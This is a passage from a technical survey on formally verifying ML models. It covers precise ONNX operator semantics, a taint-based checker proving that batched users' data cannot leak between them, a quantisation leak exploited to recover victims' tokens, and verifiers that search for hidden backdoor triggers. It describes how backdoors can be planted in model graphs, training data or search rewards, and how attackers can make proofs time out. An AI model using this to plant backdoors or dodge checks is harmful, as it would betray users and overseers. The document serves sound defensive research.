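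Much of the demand for precise definitions comes from aviation. Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti (2023), in *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation*, explain that common frameworks favour easy deployment and speed, and may change a model during export in ways that users cannot inspect. That is acceptable for ordinary applications but not for highly safety-critical ones. A forthcoming aviation standard, ARP 6983, would require the final hardware to preserve the meaning of the trained model. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) finds that ONNX's operator definitions sometimes lack details critical to preserving that meaning.

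The ONNX working group on a safety-related profile, known as SONNX, is trying to supply them. Its members include Airbus, Thales and several research institutes. Jenn, in *SONNX*, a talk at the same 2026 conference, presented the group's aims and first results. The code published with *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, a paper for a 2026 symposium, shows how the work proceeds for a single operator:

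1. The researchers describe the operator in words, in mathematical notation and with examples, and state which inputs ONNX and the stricter profile permit.
2. They write a formal definition of the mathematics in Why3, a program-verification tool.
3. They write a step-by-step implementation that works on the kind of data that a C program uses.
4. They prove that the implementation agrees with the mathematical definition, and extract C code from it.

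A companion paper does the same for whole graphs, according to *Dependable AI*, an account by Critical Software, a company in the group. The paper's high-level definition allows more than one course of execution, which suits computational graphs because some nodes, such as n1 and n3 in the example, can run in either order. The paper then proves that a concrete implementation is deterministic and correct. Engineers could test faster implementations against the verified code, but the published code covers only a subset of operators.

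Other projects work around the gap. In VNN-LIB 2.0, Roy and colleagues define precisely what information a model format must supply, including the function that each model computes. A query then has an exact meaning relative to one version of ONNX, and they stress that users should record that version, which people sometimes omit. TorchLean instead defines the network inside Lean, so specification, execution and proof all use the same definition of the graph. It does not claim to verify the fast numerical routines that a real system calls.

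### Architectures designed by a search program

When an automated search chooses the architecture, nobody has drawn up a design in advance. The only available reference is the output of the search, which an attacker may have influenced. Childress and colleagues add that a large search can produce tens of thousands of candidate graphs, too many to audit one by one, and that commercial search services rarely provide a log that outsiders can verify.

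They propose that the operators of a search declare beforehand a list of permitted modules, which are ready-made blocks of layers. Any layer in the final graph that isn't part of a listed module would fail certification. An auditor can run this check on the final graph alone. The check would catch a block that compromised search code inserts at the end, but it would miss a harmful block that a contributor had placed on the list, unless someone had reviewed the list.

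Their other main proposal is a log of every candidate's graph, random seed and reward, the score that guides the search. Each record contains a hash of the previous one, so changing an old record would invalidate all the later ones. Outsiders could then confirm that the deployed model came from the recorded search, if they had a copy of the latest hash from a source the attacker couldn't alter. An auditor could also rerun a random sample of candidates from their seeds and compare the scores.

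Childress and colleagues present both measures as research directions and report no tests of them. Neither would stop an attacker who changes the reward before the search begins. They describe a published attack in which an extra term in the reward steers the search towards vulnerable architectures. If the permitted modules are all ordinary ones, the result passes the module check, and the log accurately records a search that used the altered reward. An auditor would have to read the reward function and judge whether each term belongs there.

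## Can one prove that one user's data never reaches another user's output?

A proof is possible for many models. It must show that each user's output depends only on that user's input. This requirement is the same whatever the model does, so the proof needs neither an approved design nor a description of correct answers.

### How a batch can leak

Servers stack several users' requests as rows of one table, as in the earlier example, because handling them one at a time would leave much of the hardware idle. After one run of the model, the server returns each row of the output to the user it belongs to.

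The ONNX format doesn't isolate the rows of a batch from each other. Operators can add, compare or move values across rows, so an attacker who alters the graph can copy one user's result into another user's answer, or change another user's answer. Küchler and colleagues demonstrated both on language models. Their copying and overwriting attacks together added 19 operators to a model that had more than 4,000, and 8 kilobytes to a 5.7-gigabyte file. Attackers don't normally choose who shares a batch, so it is hard for them to target a particular person, but they can still spy on whoever is in it.

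Rows can also mix without an attack. Küchler and colleagues cite earlier findings that this can happen in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialised sub-networks. In one design, each sub-network selects its tokens from the whole batch, so one user's text can affect how the model processes another's.

### The specification

The property to prove is non-interference, which Wurm traces back to the computer scientists Goguen and Meseguer and calls the oldest formal security property. Let $X$ be a batch, $X_i$ the part that user $i$ sent, and $f(X)_i$ the part of the output that user $i$ receives. Batch isolation then means

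$$\forall i\;\forall X, X':\quad X_i = X'_i \;\Rightarrow\; f(X)_i = f(X')_i.$$

If user $i$ sends the same request in two batches, user $i$ must get the same answer, whatever the other users send.

In the earlier example of a node that swaps two users' results, suppose user 1 sends (1, 0) and user 2 sends (0, 3). The network computes 3 for user 1 and 0 for user 2, so after the swap user 1 receives 0. If user 2 sends (1, 0) instead, user 1 receives 3. User 1's result has changed even though user 1's request has not, which the condition forbids.

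Wurm argues that exact non-interference is the wrong specification for a trained model, because if the secret correlates with anything else in the training data, the network will fail it, usually by a margin too small to matter. This objection makes sense when the secret is one part of a single input, such as a person's age in a loan application. It is much weaker when the secret is another user's data, because a model that processes each row separately satisfies exact non-interference whatever its weights are.

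### Following the labels

Küchler and colleagues built the Batch Isolation Checker to prove this property for ONNX graphs. It uses taint analysis, which marks data at its source and follows the marks through a computation. Security researchers often use taint analysis to find possible leaks in ordinary software. A model's graph has simpler control flow, so the same technique can prove that there is no leak.

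The checker gives every array in the graph a second array of the same shape, called a shadow tensor. Each entry in the shadow tensor records which users may have influenced the corresponding value. The analysis then has three stages:

1. **Initialisation.** The checker labels each user's part of the input with that user's number. Weights and other constants get a neutral label. The checker also records which label each part of the output should have.
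2. **Propagation.** It goes through the graph in order and works out the labels of each operator's results from the labels of its inputs.
3. **Verification.** It compares the labels that reach the output with the expected ones. If they all match, it certifies the graph, and otherwise it reports a possible leak.

The rules for the propagation stage are mostly much simpler than the operators themselves:

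| What the operator does | Examples | Rule for the labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changes each value separately | Relu, Sin | Keep the label |
| Combines two values | Add, And | Merge their labels |
| Combines many values | ReduceMax, MatMul, Conv | Merge the labels of all the values behind each result |
| Rearranges values | Reshape, Flatten | Rearrange the labels in the same way |
| Reads or writes at chosen positions | Gather, Scatter | A custom rule for each operator |
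| Generates random values | RandomNormal | Mark the result as random |

The rules also have to cover influence without copying. Suppose a condition on user 1's data decides which of two constants goes into user 2's answer. None of user 1's numbers reaches user 2, but user 2 can tell whether the condition held. The result therefore needs user 1's label as well.

If each operator's rule is correct, matching labels amount to a proof, because a value without user 2's label cannot change when user 2's request changes. This is true of the inputs and the weights, and a correct rule keeps it true of an operator's results whenever it is true of the operator's inputs. The graph has no cycles, so it holds for each node in turn, up to and including the output.

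### Why two numbers are enough

Any subset of the users in a batch might influence a value, so a complete record would need one bit per user for every value in the model. Küchler and colleagues instead store only the lowest and the highest label, together with a set of flags. They merge two such records as follows:

$$(F, a, b) \star (G, c, d) = \bigl(F \cup G,\ \min(a, c),\ \max(b, d)\bigr).$$

A value that depends only on user 2 has the record $(\emptyset, 2, 2)$. If an operator combines it with a value from user 5, the result has the record $(\emptyset, 2, 5)$. Merging in a value from user 3 leaves this record unchanged, so the record does not show whether user 3 was involved. The check still works, because it only has to determine whether the expected user is the only one. The lowest and highest labels are equal exactly when one user is involved. As more values are merged in, the lowest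 label can only fall and the highest can only rise, so once the two labels differ, they can never become equal again.

The neutral label is $e = (\emptyset, +\infty, -\infty)$. Merging it with any other label leaves that label unchanged, since $\min(+\infty, a) = a$ and $\max(-\infty, b) = b$. Multiplying a user's data by a weight therefore doesn't change the data's label. The grouping of the merges doesn't affect the result either, so the labels form a monoid, which is a set with an associative operation and an identity element.

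For a batch of 64 users, the complete record would take 64 bits per value, while the two numbers fit into 14.

The flags distinguish random values from fixed ones. A Gather operator whose positions are stored constants always reads the same entries, so the checker can follow exactly where the data goes. If the positions are random, the rule has to allow for every position the operator might read.

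### An example with two users

Suppose user 1 sends (3, −1) and user 2 sends (−2, 5). The example involves no randomness, so the table shows only the lowest and highest labels.

| Step | User 1's values | User 2's values | Labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input | 3, −1 | −2, 5 | (1, 1) for user 1, (2, 2) for user 2 |
| ReLU | 3, 0 | 0, 5 | Unchanged |
| Maximum for each user | 3 | 5 | (1, 1) and (2, 2) |
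| Maximum of the whole batch | 5 (shared) | 5 (shared) | (1, 2) |

A model that returned each user's own maximum would pass. Suppose instead that the model divides each user's maximum by the maximum of the whole batch. User 1 receives 3/5 = 0.6, but would have received 0.1 if user 2 had sent 30 instead of 5. The checker finds the label (1, 2) where it should be (1, 1) and reports a leak.

The labels in the table do not depend on the numbers the users sent, so one pass covers every possible input of that size. If an attacker adds a branch that copies user 2's result to user 1 only when a trigger is present, the label at user 1's output is (1, 2), however rare the trigger. If the graph always swaps the two results, user 1's output has the label (2, 2). That output depends on only one user, but the wrong one, so the checker compares the labels with the expected ones.

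### The leak in dynamic quantisation

The same kind of mixing occurs in a standard technique for making models cheaper to run. Quantisation stores numbers with fewer bits, and dynamic quantisation chooses the conversion while the model is running, based on the values it has to convert. ONNX's *DynamicQuantizeLinear*, the specification of an operator that does this, converts ordinary floating-point numbers to whole numbers from 0 to 255. The operator first computes a scale:

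$$\text{scale} = \frac{\max(0, \max x) - \min(0, \min x)}{255}.$$

It then divides each value by the scale, rounds the result and adds an offset, which is 0 if no value is negative. The maximum and minimum are taken over the whole array, which includes every user in the batch.

Suppose user 1 sends (0.44, 1.23) to the small network, and the server quantises the batch before the first operation and converts it back. If no value in the batch is negative, user 2's largest value determines what happens to user 1's data:

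| User 2's largest value | Scale | User 1's stored values | After conversion back | User 1's output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.55 | 0.01 | 44, 123 | 0.44, 1.23 | 0.65 |
| 25.5 | 0.1 | 4, 12 | 0.4, 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 255 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 |

User 1 sends the same request each time but gets three different answers. User 2 can therefore spoil user 1's result, and user 1 can learn roughly how large user 2's values are.

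Küchler and colleagues thought this leak might be difficult to exploit. About a year later, Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Quantamination*, exploited it in the laboratory. They used three small language models, with 1 million to 135 million parameters, and batches of two requests, one from the attacker and one from the victim. The victim's text slightly changed the attacker's output, and the researchers used these changes to recover at least 99.6% of the victim's tokens. That figure excludes attempts that took longer than four hours. For the two general-purpose models, 96 and 88 out of 100 attempts on Wikipedia text finished in time. For the third model, which was trained only on children's stories, 12 attempts on Wikipedia text and 8 on news finished in time.

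The attack worked less well when the attacker could not list the possible secrets. With image classifiers, Foerster and colleagues nearly always identified which of 10,000 known images of handwritten digits the victim had sent. When they removed that image from the list and tried to infer only which digit it showed, they were right 10% to 16% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Commercial services also add noise. When the researchers sent the same prompt to a hosted model 20 times, the probabilities in the replies varied even with the setting that should remove randomness. They did not report an attack on a live service, so it is uncertain how much an attacker could recover from one.

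A simple fix is to compute a separate scale for each token, so that other users' values play no part in the conversion. Foerster and colleagues note that this is also more accurate and can be faster on modern graphics processors. Most servers for language models already scale per token when they quantise to 8-bit integers. Whole-batch scaling is still the default in ONNX Runtime's and PyTorch's dynamic quantisation tools, and in one mode of vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. In that mode, vLLM quantises the values itself while the model runs, so an analysis of the model file alone would not reveal the leak.

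### Results on public models

Küchler and colleagues tested the checker on models from the ONNX Community, a collection on Hugging Face. The collection had 546 repositories in May 2025, and they selected the 519 with permissive licences. Many repositories offer the same model at several levels of precision, and the researchers kept the 8-bit integer and 16-bit floating-point versions. This left 1,680 files totalling about a terabyte.

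| Result | Files | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proved free of leaks between users | 361 | 21% |
| Leak found | 269 | 16% |
| No verdict | 1,050 | 63% |

Küchler and colleagues traced the leaks to DynamicQuantizeLinear, an operator that produces 8-bit integers. Among the files that received a verdict, 43% leaked, but this figure is weak evidence of how common leaks are in models generally, because the researchers deliberately included the 8-bit version of each model.

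To receive a verdict, a file had to get through several preparatory steps:

- ONNX's standard checker had to accept the file.
- The size of every array had to be known once the researchers had fixed the input sizes. This excludes models in which the data itself determines the size of an array.
- The model had to use batching, and the researchers had to know which dimension of each input and output separated the users. They set defaults based on the names of the inputs and checked special cases by hand.
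- The checker needed a label rule for every operator in the graph.

The 1,050 files without a verdict are therefore not necessarily suspicious. Some of these obstacles should matter less to a company that deploys a single model, because its engineers know how they configured it. If the model still can't be certified, the company could run it on one request at a time, which avoids the problem but loses the efficiency of batching.

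Checking even the most complex models took less than 30 minutes on a rented machine with 32 virtual processors. Leaking models took longer because the checker logged every violation, although it could stop at the first one. The analysis has to run only once per model for a given set of input sizes.

Küchler and colleagues argue that the checker must detect their backdoors by construction, because those backdoors move data between users. They did not measure how many backdoors it catches. Their argument holds if the label rules are correct, so confidence in the checker depends more on those rules than on the experiment.

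### Fixed sizes and correct rules

A graph can read the size of its input, so an attacker could build a branch that activates only at a size the checker didn't analyse, such as a batch of 17. Küchler and colleagues therefore recommend checking every variant a company deploys.

Checking each input size separately could require many checks. A language model that accepted up to 32 requests at once, each up to 4,096 tokens long, would have 131,072 combinations of batch size and length. At one minute each, checking them all would take 91 days. Sizes can also change within a single response, because language models usually store intermediate results for earlier tokens in a cache, which grows with each new token. A practical solution would be to pad all inputs and caches to a few standard sizes and certify only those. The server would then have to reject any other size.

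An incorrect label rule could lead the checker to certify a leaking model. This might easily happen with DynamicQuantizeLinear, because its main output has the same shape as its input and each output number seems to correspond to one input number. If a programmer had treated it like Relu and kept the labels, the checker would have missed all 269 leaks. The mathematical argument that merging never loses track of a second user would still have been correct, because the error would lie in the rule for one operator.

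Küchler and colleagues published their code, so others can inspect the rules. Formal definitions of the operators, such as those the SONNX group is writing, would also make it possible to prove each rule correct. The checker also relies on other software. ONNX lists as a known limitation that its own checker and its shape inference, which works out array sizes, have had only limited formal verification.

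### The server around the graph

Besides a faithful compiler, the proof assumes a server that sends each answer to the right user and returns each user's cache to the right place. It also assumes that a user's position in the batch reveals nothing. If the server sorted requests by content, for instance, positions would carry information that the labels don't track.

Servers sometimes mix up users' data. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, tested vLLM and a similar program called SGLang by sending them many overlapping requests with varied timing. They reported 15 vulnerabilities. The developers have confirmed 10, seven of which broke the isolation between requests.

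In one case, the server reused outdated cache data from another request. Zhao and colleagues reproduced the bug while a model was solving school mathematics problems. The victim's answers remained fluent but were sometimes wrong, and the server reported no error. The answers stayed stable when an ordinary request, rather than an attacking one, ran alongside the victim's. Three unrelated attacking prompts produced identical corrupted answers, so the bug seems to have let an attacker damage another user's answer without choosing what it said. This still violates non-interference, because the victim's answer depended on who else was using the server.

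A certificate for the model's graph would have been correct but would not have prevented these failures. Ruling them out would also require verifying the server software, which is much harder because its state changes as requests arrive and finish.

### Timing

The specification covers what an answer contains but not when it arrives. Requests in a batch advance together, so one that needs a lot of computation slows down the others. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) found that the time per output token for a request with 10,000 tokens of context rose by 38% when it shared a batch with one 128,000-token request, and by 80% with two. A user could therefore roughly infer how much work the other requests in the batch involve, even if the graph has a certificate.

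Timing can also reveal something about the content of a request. Many servers save time by reusing stored results when two prompts begin with the same text. The second prompt then gets its first token sooner, which suggests to its sender that someone has recently used the same opening. *Isonomy* (2026) measures this leak and proposes a defence. In one test, where the attacker and the victim used the same account, the attacker picked the victim's prompt out of eight candidates in 28% of trials, against 12.5% by chance. The defence hides the time saved by reusing results from other people's requests. With it, the attacker did no better than chance, within the precision of the measurements, and the server kept 98% of its normal throughput in one workload.

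A server that needs protection against both kinds of leak would have to combine the Batch Isolation Checker with a defence of this kind.

### Harmless graphs that fail the check

The checker can also reject a model that doesn't leak. Suppose a graph computes the sum $s$ of all the values in a batch and adds $s - s$ to user 1's output. In exact arithmetic this adds zero. But the checker, like the simple verifier in the earlier $y - y$ example, doesn't account for the cancellation, so it labels user 1's output (1, 2) and rejects the graph.

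The checker is therefore incomplete. An exact method would compare two copies of the network that receive the same data from one user and different data from the others. It would accept this graph, but Wurm shows that the exact problem is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks, so probably no method can solve every case quickly.

Rejecting such graphs is sometimes right in practice. Suppose the graph adds $s$ to user 1's value and then subtracts it. The result should be user 1's value, but in 32-bit arithmetic, adding 100,000,000 to 0.44 gives exactly 100,000,000, and subtracting 100,000,000 then leaves 0. User 2 could therefore erase user 1's value by making $s$ very large. The labels account for this because they record every value used in the calculation, even those that should cancel. An engineer who is certain that a rejected graph is harmless can usually remove the redundant steps and rerun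 the checker.

### Backdoors within a single request

The checker tests only for influence between users, so a certified model can still contain a backdoor that acts within one user's request. The six-node file from the previous section, which returns 100 whenever $x_1$ equals 7, would receive a certificate because it processes each row separately. So would the image classifier that Bober-Irizar and colleagues altered, provided it processes each image in a batch separately. Its checkerboard trigger changes the answer only for the image that contains it.

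The user who sends the trigger is not necessarily the attacker. A user might ask a language model to summarise a web page where an attacker has placed the trigger. The page's text then becomes part of that user's request and gets the same label as the rest, so every label at the output would match even if the hidden branch rewrote the whole summary.

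## Can a verifier prove that a model has no hidden trigger?

A batch-isolation certificate does not cover what happens within a single request. Ruling out a hidden trigger there requires a proof that no input in a stated set makes the model misbehave. Verifiers can prove this for small networks and for exactly described triggers. Whether they can do so for a model of realistic size depends on which inputs the proof covers and how much of the network the verifier can analyse in the time allowed.

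### How a verifier handles a ReLU

Once training has set the weights, a layer that multiplies its inputs by constants and adds the results is linear, and standard software can optimise over very large systems of linear equations. ReLUs make verification difficult because each one has two cases, depending on whether its input is negative. ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks that researchers often use as a benchmark, has 300 ReLUs per network. That makes up to $2^{300}$ combinations of cases, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, which is too many for a verifier to check one by one.

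The bump function that an attacker could hide in a network's weights is small enough to show how:

$$b(t) = \mathrm{ReLU}(t-6) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t-7) + \mathrm{ReLU}(t-8).$$

Suppose $t$ lies between 0 and 10 and the verifier has to prove that $b(t)$ is at most 2. The bound holds because the maximum value of $b(t)$ is 1.

Interval bounds, as in the earlier $y - y$ example, take the least computation. The input of the first ReLU lies between −6 and 4, so its output lies between 0 and 4. Similarly, the second output lies between 0 and 3, and the third between 0 and 2. The upper bound on $b$ is therefore $4 - 2 \cdot 0 + 2 = 6$, so the verifier cannot prove the statement. The bound is loose because this method ignores how the outputs are related. The first ReLU outputs 4 only when $t = 10$, where the second outputs 3, not 0. In a deep network, each layer's intervals are computed from the loose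 intervals of the layer before, so the error usually grows.

Linear bounds keep part of the connection by enclosing each ReLU between straight lines. For $t$ between 0 and 10, $\mathrm{ReLU}(t-6)$ never exceeds $0.4t$, and $\mathrm{ReLU}(t-8)$ never exceeds $0.2t$. The middle ReLU is always at least $\alpha(t-7)$, for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Together these give

$$b(t) \le 0.4t + 0.2t - 2\alpha(t-7).$$

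With $\alpha = 0.3$ the terms in $t$ cancel and the bound is 4.2, the lowest any slope gives. This is better than 6 but still too high.

The verifier can split the problem into cases, a method called branch and bound. If $t$ is at most 7, the second and third ReLUs output 0, and $b(t) = \mathrm{ReLU}(t-6)$ is at most 1. If $t$ is at least 7, the first two ReLUs output their inputs unchanged, and the linear bound for the third again gives at most 1. One split therefore proves the statement. In a larger network, many ReLUs may need splitting, and each split can double the number of cases.

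Constraint solvers such as Reluplex and Marabou approach the same problem from the other side. They look for a $t$ between 0 and 10 with $b(t) > 2$, treating each ReLU as a choice between its two cases. If no choice leads to a solution, the statement holds. Mixed-integer programming writes the choice as a variable $\delta$ that must be 0 or 1. For the first ReLU, with input $z = t - 6$ and output $y$, the constraints are

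$$y \ge 0,\quad y \ge z,\quad y \le 4\delta,\quad y \le z + 6(1-\delta).$$

Setting $\delta = 0$ forces $y$ to be 0, and setting $\delta = 1$ forces it to equal $z$. If $\delta$ can also take values between 0 and 1, the constraints give the same line, $0.4t$, as the linear method. The approaches are therefore closely related, and current tools combine them. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN, the winner of VNN-COMP 2026, computes linear bounds on a graphics processor, tunes their slopes, splits cases where necessary, and adds mixed-integer programming for smaller networks.

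If the specification is false, a complete search also finds an input that violates it. A verifier trying to prove $b(t) \le 0.5$ will eventually return a value such as $t = 7$, however narrow the attacker has made the bump. So a verifier can find a trigger that random testing would almost certainly miss, if the trigger lies in the set of inputs and the search finishes.

### Why proofs near clean inputs miss the trigger

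Robustness proofs for image classifiers are usually local, meaning that each one covers only a small neighbourhood of one known image. A function of two inputs shows the problem:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 - 20\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 0.9).$$

Suppose both inputs lie between 0 and 1 and a positive result means "accept". The owner picks the clean input (0.5, 0.2) and lets each coordinate change by at most 0.1. Then $x_2$ is at most 0.3, the ReLU outputs 0, and $f$ equals $x_1$, which is at least 0.4. This correctly proves that the model accepts every input in that range. The input (0.5, 1) is outside the range. There the ReLU outputs 0.1 and $f$ is $0.5 - 2 = -1.5$, so the model does not accept it.

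More clean inputs don't help if they all lie far from the trigger. If the owner had a million inputs, all with $x_2$ below 0.7, none of their neighbourhoods would reach 0.9, so $f$ would equal $x_1$ in all of them. The hidden branch doesn't make the proofs harder, because interval bounds are enough to show that the ReLU stays at 0 throughout each neighbourhood, and the verifier can then ignore it.

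The solver search that Childress and colleagues propose is local in the same way. For $f$, it would find nothing, and the owner would receive a true certificate for a model with a working backdoor. In practice, researchers use even smaller neighbourhoods than the one in this example. In the vision-transformer and certified-training benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe, the limit on the change to each colour value of a pixel is between 1/255 and 8/255 of the full range. The checkerboard trigger changes values by half the range, which is about 16 times the largest of these limits.

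Widening the neighbourhood to half the range would include the checkerboard, but no useful classifier could pass. The pixel-by-pixel average of a cat picture and a dog picture differs from each by at most half the range at every pixel, so to pass, the classifier would have to label the average both "cat" and "dog".

### One stamp on many images

Pham and Sun (2022), in *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, let a few pixels take any value and kept the rest of the image unchanged. This set of inputs fits a trigger better than one in which every pixel can change slightly.

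The trigger considered here is a small rectangular stamp that replaces the pixels beneath it, at the same position on every image. Its success rate is the share of stamped test images to which the network assigns the attacker's chosen label, called the target. The aim is to show that no stamp of a given size reaches a success rate of $\theta$ for a given target. There are too many possible stamps to test them all. In a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, a stamp of 3 by 3 pixels has 676 possible positions, and with 256 levels of brightness there are about $5 \times 10^{21}$ different stamps for each position.

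Checking one image at a time would not be informative, because even an honest network often has some stamp that changes its answer on a particular image. A backdoor is different in that the same stamp works on many images. Pham and Sun therefore take $K$ images at once and proceed as follows:

1. For each position, they treat the stamp's pixels as unknowns. All other pixels keep the values they have in the image.
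2. They compute linear bounds on the network's output for each image, using a method called DeepPoly. This is a form of abstract interpretation, in which a program calculates with sets of possible values instead of single ones.
3. If the bounds show that the target label cannot win on one of the images, no stamp at this position works on all of them, and the program moves to the next position.
4. Otherwise, a solver looks for one stamp that satisfies the constraints of all $K$ images together.
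5. Because the bounds are loose, the solver may return a stamp that doesn't work on the real network. The program tries it out and, if it fails, searches for a working stamp by numerical optimisation.

The result is "safe" if the program has excluded every position, "unsafe" if it has found a working stamp, and "unknown" otherwise.

A "safe" result proves only that no stamp works on all $K$ of those images. To bound the success rate, Pham and Sun repeat the check on random samples. A stamp with a success rate of at least $\theta$ would work on all $K$ images in a random sample with probability at least $\theta^K$. For $\theta = 0.9$ and $K = 5$, this is $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$, so if such a stamp existed, we would expect at most about 41% of the rounds to come back "safe". If nearly all of them do, the stamp almost certainly doesn't exist.

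A statistical test determines when the rounds stop. With error rates of 1%, the test took 95 rounds for label 0 and 188 for label 2 on one small network. Ninety-five is the minimum at these settings, so every round for label 0 must have returned "safe".

With one image per round ($K = 1$), a working stamp nearly always exists and the test proves nothing, but with thousands the check would run out of time. Lowering $\theta$ also makes the check take longer, because a weaker backdoor is less likely to show up in a sample. At $\theta = 0.8$ and $K = 5$, the smallest possible number of rounds rises from 95 to 155.

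### What the experiments found

Pham and Sun tested 51 networks that recognise handwritten digits, all trained on clean data. Most had three to five hidden layers with 10 to 50 neurons each. The stamp measured 3 by 3 pixels.

The first experiment used only the check on fixed images, with the first 100 test images and each of the ten digits as the target. The check returned "safe" in 455 of 510 cases (89%), including all the cases for six larger networks. One of these networks had 1,024 neurons in each layer and took nearly four hours. A "safe" result rules out only a stamp that works on all 100 images, so a stamp that works on 99 of them could still exist.

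The full method, with repeated sampling, is much slower, so they applied it to only six networks. The table gives four of the results for $\theta = 0.9$ and $K = 5$, and one network for which every run timed out. Sigmoid and tanh are smooth alternatives to ReLU.

| Network | Targets verified | Average time per target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU, 3 layers of 10 | 10 of 10 | 32 minutes |
| Sigmoid, 3 layers of 10 | 10 of 10 | 47 minutes |
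| ReLU, 5 layers of 50 | 10 of 10 | 5.7 hours |
| Sigmoid, 5 layers of 50 | 9 of 10 | 7.9 hours |
| Tanh, 5 layers of 50 | 0 of 10 | 10 hours (the limit) |

A network with five layers of 50 neurons has about 50,000 weights, which is tiny by current standards.

For the remaining network, a small one with tanh, the program found working stamps for the labels 2 and 5 when $\theta$ was 0.8, although nobody had planted them. Pham and Sun suggest that they are universal adversarial perturbations, patterns that happen to mislead a network on most images. Finding a trigger therefore reveals a real weakness, but doesn't necessarily show that someone attacked the network.

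In a separate experiment, they planted backdoors in 45 networks by adding a white square to a fifth of the training images. The program recovered the exact square in all 33 networks where the attack had worked, in 50 seconds on average. The test favoured the program, because they gave it only images on which the square was known to work.

### What the certificate covers

The certificate means that, with a small chance of error, no stamp of this size, at any fixed position, makes the network give this label to at least 90% of images like those in the test set. The 1% error rate applies to each label separately, so for ten labels the chance that at least one certificate is wrong could approach 10%.

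Within these limits, the proof covers triggers planted by adding a branch to the graph as well as those planted by poisoning the training data, as long as the verifier has correct bounds for every operator in the branch. Pham and Sun tested only triggers planted by data poisoning.

An attacker who knows the limits can design a backdoor that falls outside them, such as one that uses a stamp of 4 by 4 pixels or one that works on 80% of images. If the defender doesn't know the trigger's shape, Pham and Sun suggest choosing a square large enough to cover it. This fails for a trigger made of two pixels in opposite corners, because the covering square is then the whole image, and every network has a "trigger" of that size, namely any picture of the target class.

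Triggers that depend on the image are mostly out of scope too. The method could handle a pattern that the attacker blends into each image at a known strength. Pham and Sun see no easy way to describe triggers such as a natural-looking reflection, whose position varies with the scene. They also expect the method to often return "unknown" for triggers that cover the whole image, because the bounds become too loose.

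Even so, this was a clear advance over the only earlier certificates against backdoors that they knew of, which added random noise and analysed the average result. Those certificates covered two-pixel triggers on a toy two-layer network with two possible answers. In 2026, Wurm formalised nearly the same problem and showed that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no modest number of robustness checks can replace the search over triggers.

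### How large a network can verifiers handle?

Childress and colleagues put the limit at roughly ten million parameters (weights and similar learned numbers). Beyond that, they write, verifiers run out of time or produce bounds too loose to be useful. Elsewhere they say tens of millions.

The annual verification competition has grown quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported eight teams and 25 benchmarks, and the 2026 competition had eleven teams and 30 benchmarks. That year, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track (94%), meaning that it returned either a proof or a counterexample within the time limit. When researchers first tried to verify ACAS Xu, the instances took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 of them with a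 limit of about two minutes each.

The benchmarks below differ in the size of the network and in the number of inputs that may vary:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Varying inputs | Solved by the best tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 of 12 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Image generation from a few settings | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
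| Classification of small colour images | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |

The networks that generate images are up to eighteen times as large as the largest classifier in the table, but they were easier to verify, probably because only five inputs vary. The α,β-CROWN team, which designed the classification benchmark, had also removed its easiest instances. Another benchmark uses VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN scored 2,344 out of 2,400 points across the 24 benchmarks of the main track, each worth at most 100. It must therefore have solved some instances of every benchmark, including the one with VGG-16. However, some of the VGG-16 instances let only a single pixel change, and a solved instance may be a counterexample rather than a proof.

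The difficulty of verification therefore depends less on the number of parameters than on how many input values vary, by how much, and how many ReLUs could be either active or inactive as a result, so ten million parameters is not a fixed limit. If the inputs vary so little that nearly every ReLU stays on one side of zero, even a very large network is almost linear over that range.

For transformers, the type of network behind current language models, the figure is far too optimistic. The two vision transformers in the competition have 68,000 and 76,000 parameters, less than a hundredth of the supposed limit. The benchmark's designers deliberately made them shallow and narrow, and replaced one standard component with one that is easier to analyse. Tight linear bounds are harder to find for transformers because they multiply together values that both depend on the input, whereas an ordinary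 layer multiplies such values by constants. The language model in which Küchler and colleagues planted their backdoors takes up 5.7 gigabytes. Even at four bytes per parameter, it has about 19,000 times as many parameters as the larger of the two vision transformers.

The competition does include a text benchmark, safeNLP, but it avoids this problem. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifiers analyse only a classifier with about 4,000 parameters that takes those numbers as input. They prove that the classifier gives the right answer throughout a box that contains several rewordings of the same sentence. The proof does not cover the language model, where a rare word could trigger a backdoor and produce numbers far outside the box.

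Local proofs also still take a lot of computation for ordinary image classifiers. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed the benchmark on certified training, ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness questions about six networks trained with a method designed to make them provably robust. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per question, the verifier still timed out on 5% of the questions overall and on 14% for one network.

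### Attackers can make a proof harder

All these figures come from networks whose builders were not trying to obstruct the verifier, but an attacker might. One competition benchmark uses ReluSplitter, a tool that makes a network harder to verify without changing the function it computes. It replaces ReLUs that are always active or always inactive with ReLUs that can be either. Its developers wanted harder tests for verifiers, but an attacker could use the same idea to make every proof attempt time out. A defender can respond by refusing any model that a verifier cannot certify, but at present this would exclude nearly every large model, with or without a hidden trigger.

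The verifier may also contain errors. SoundnessBench, another of the competition's benchmarks, contains networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples that standard searches tend to miss. A backdoor presents a similar problem, and a wrong "proved" would do the most harm there. Ladner and colleagues list one incorrect result for α,β-CROWN in the main track, none for the tools in second and third place, and 94 for NeuralSAT in fourth. These counts include cases where a tool reported a counterexample but failed to supply it, so not all of them were false proofs.

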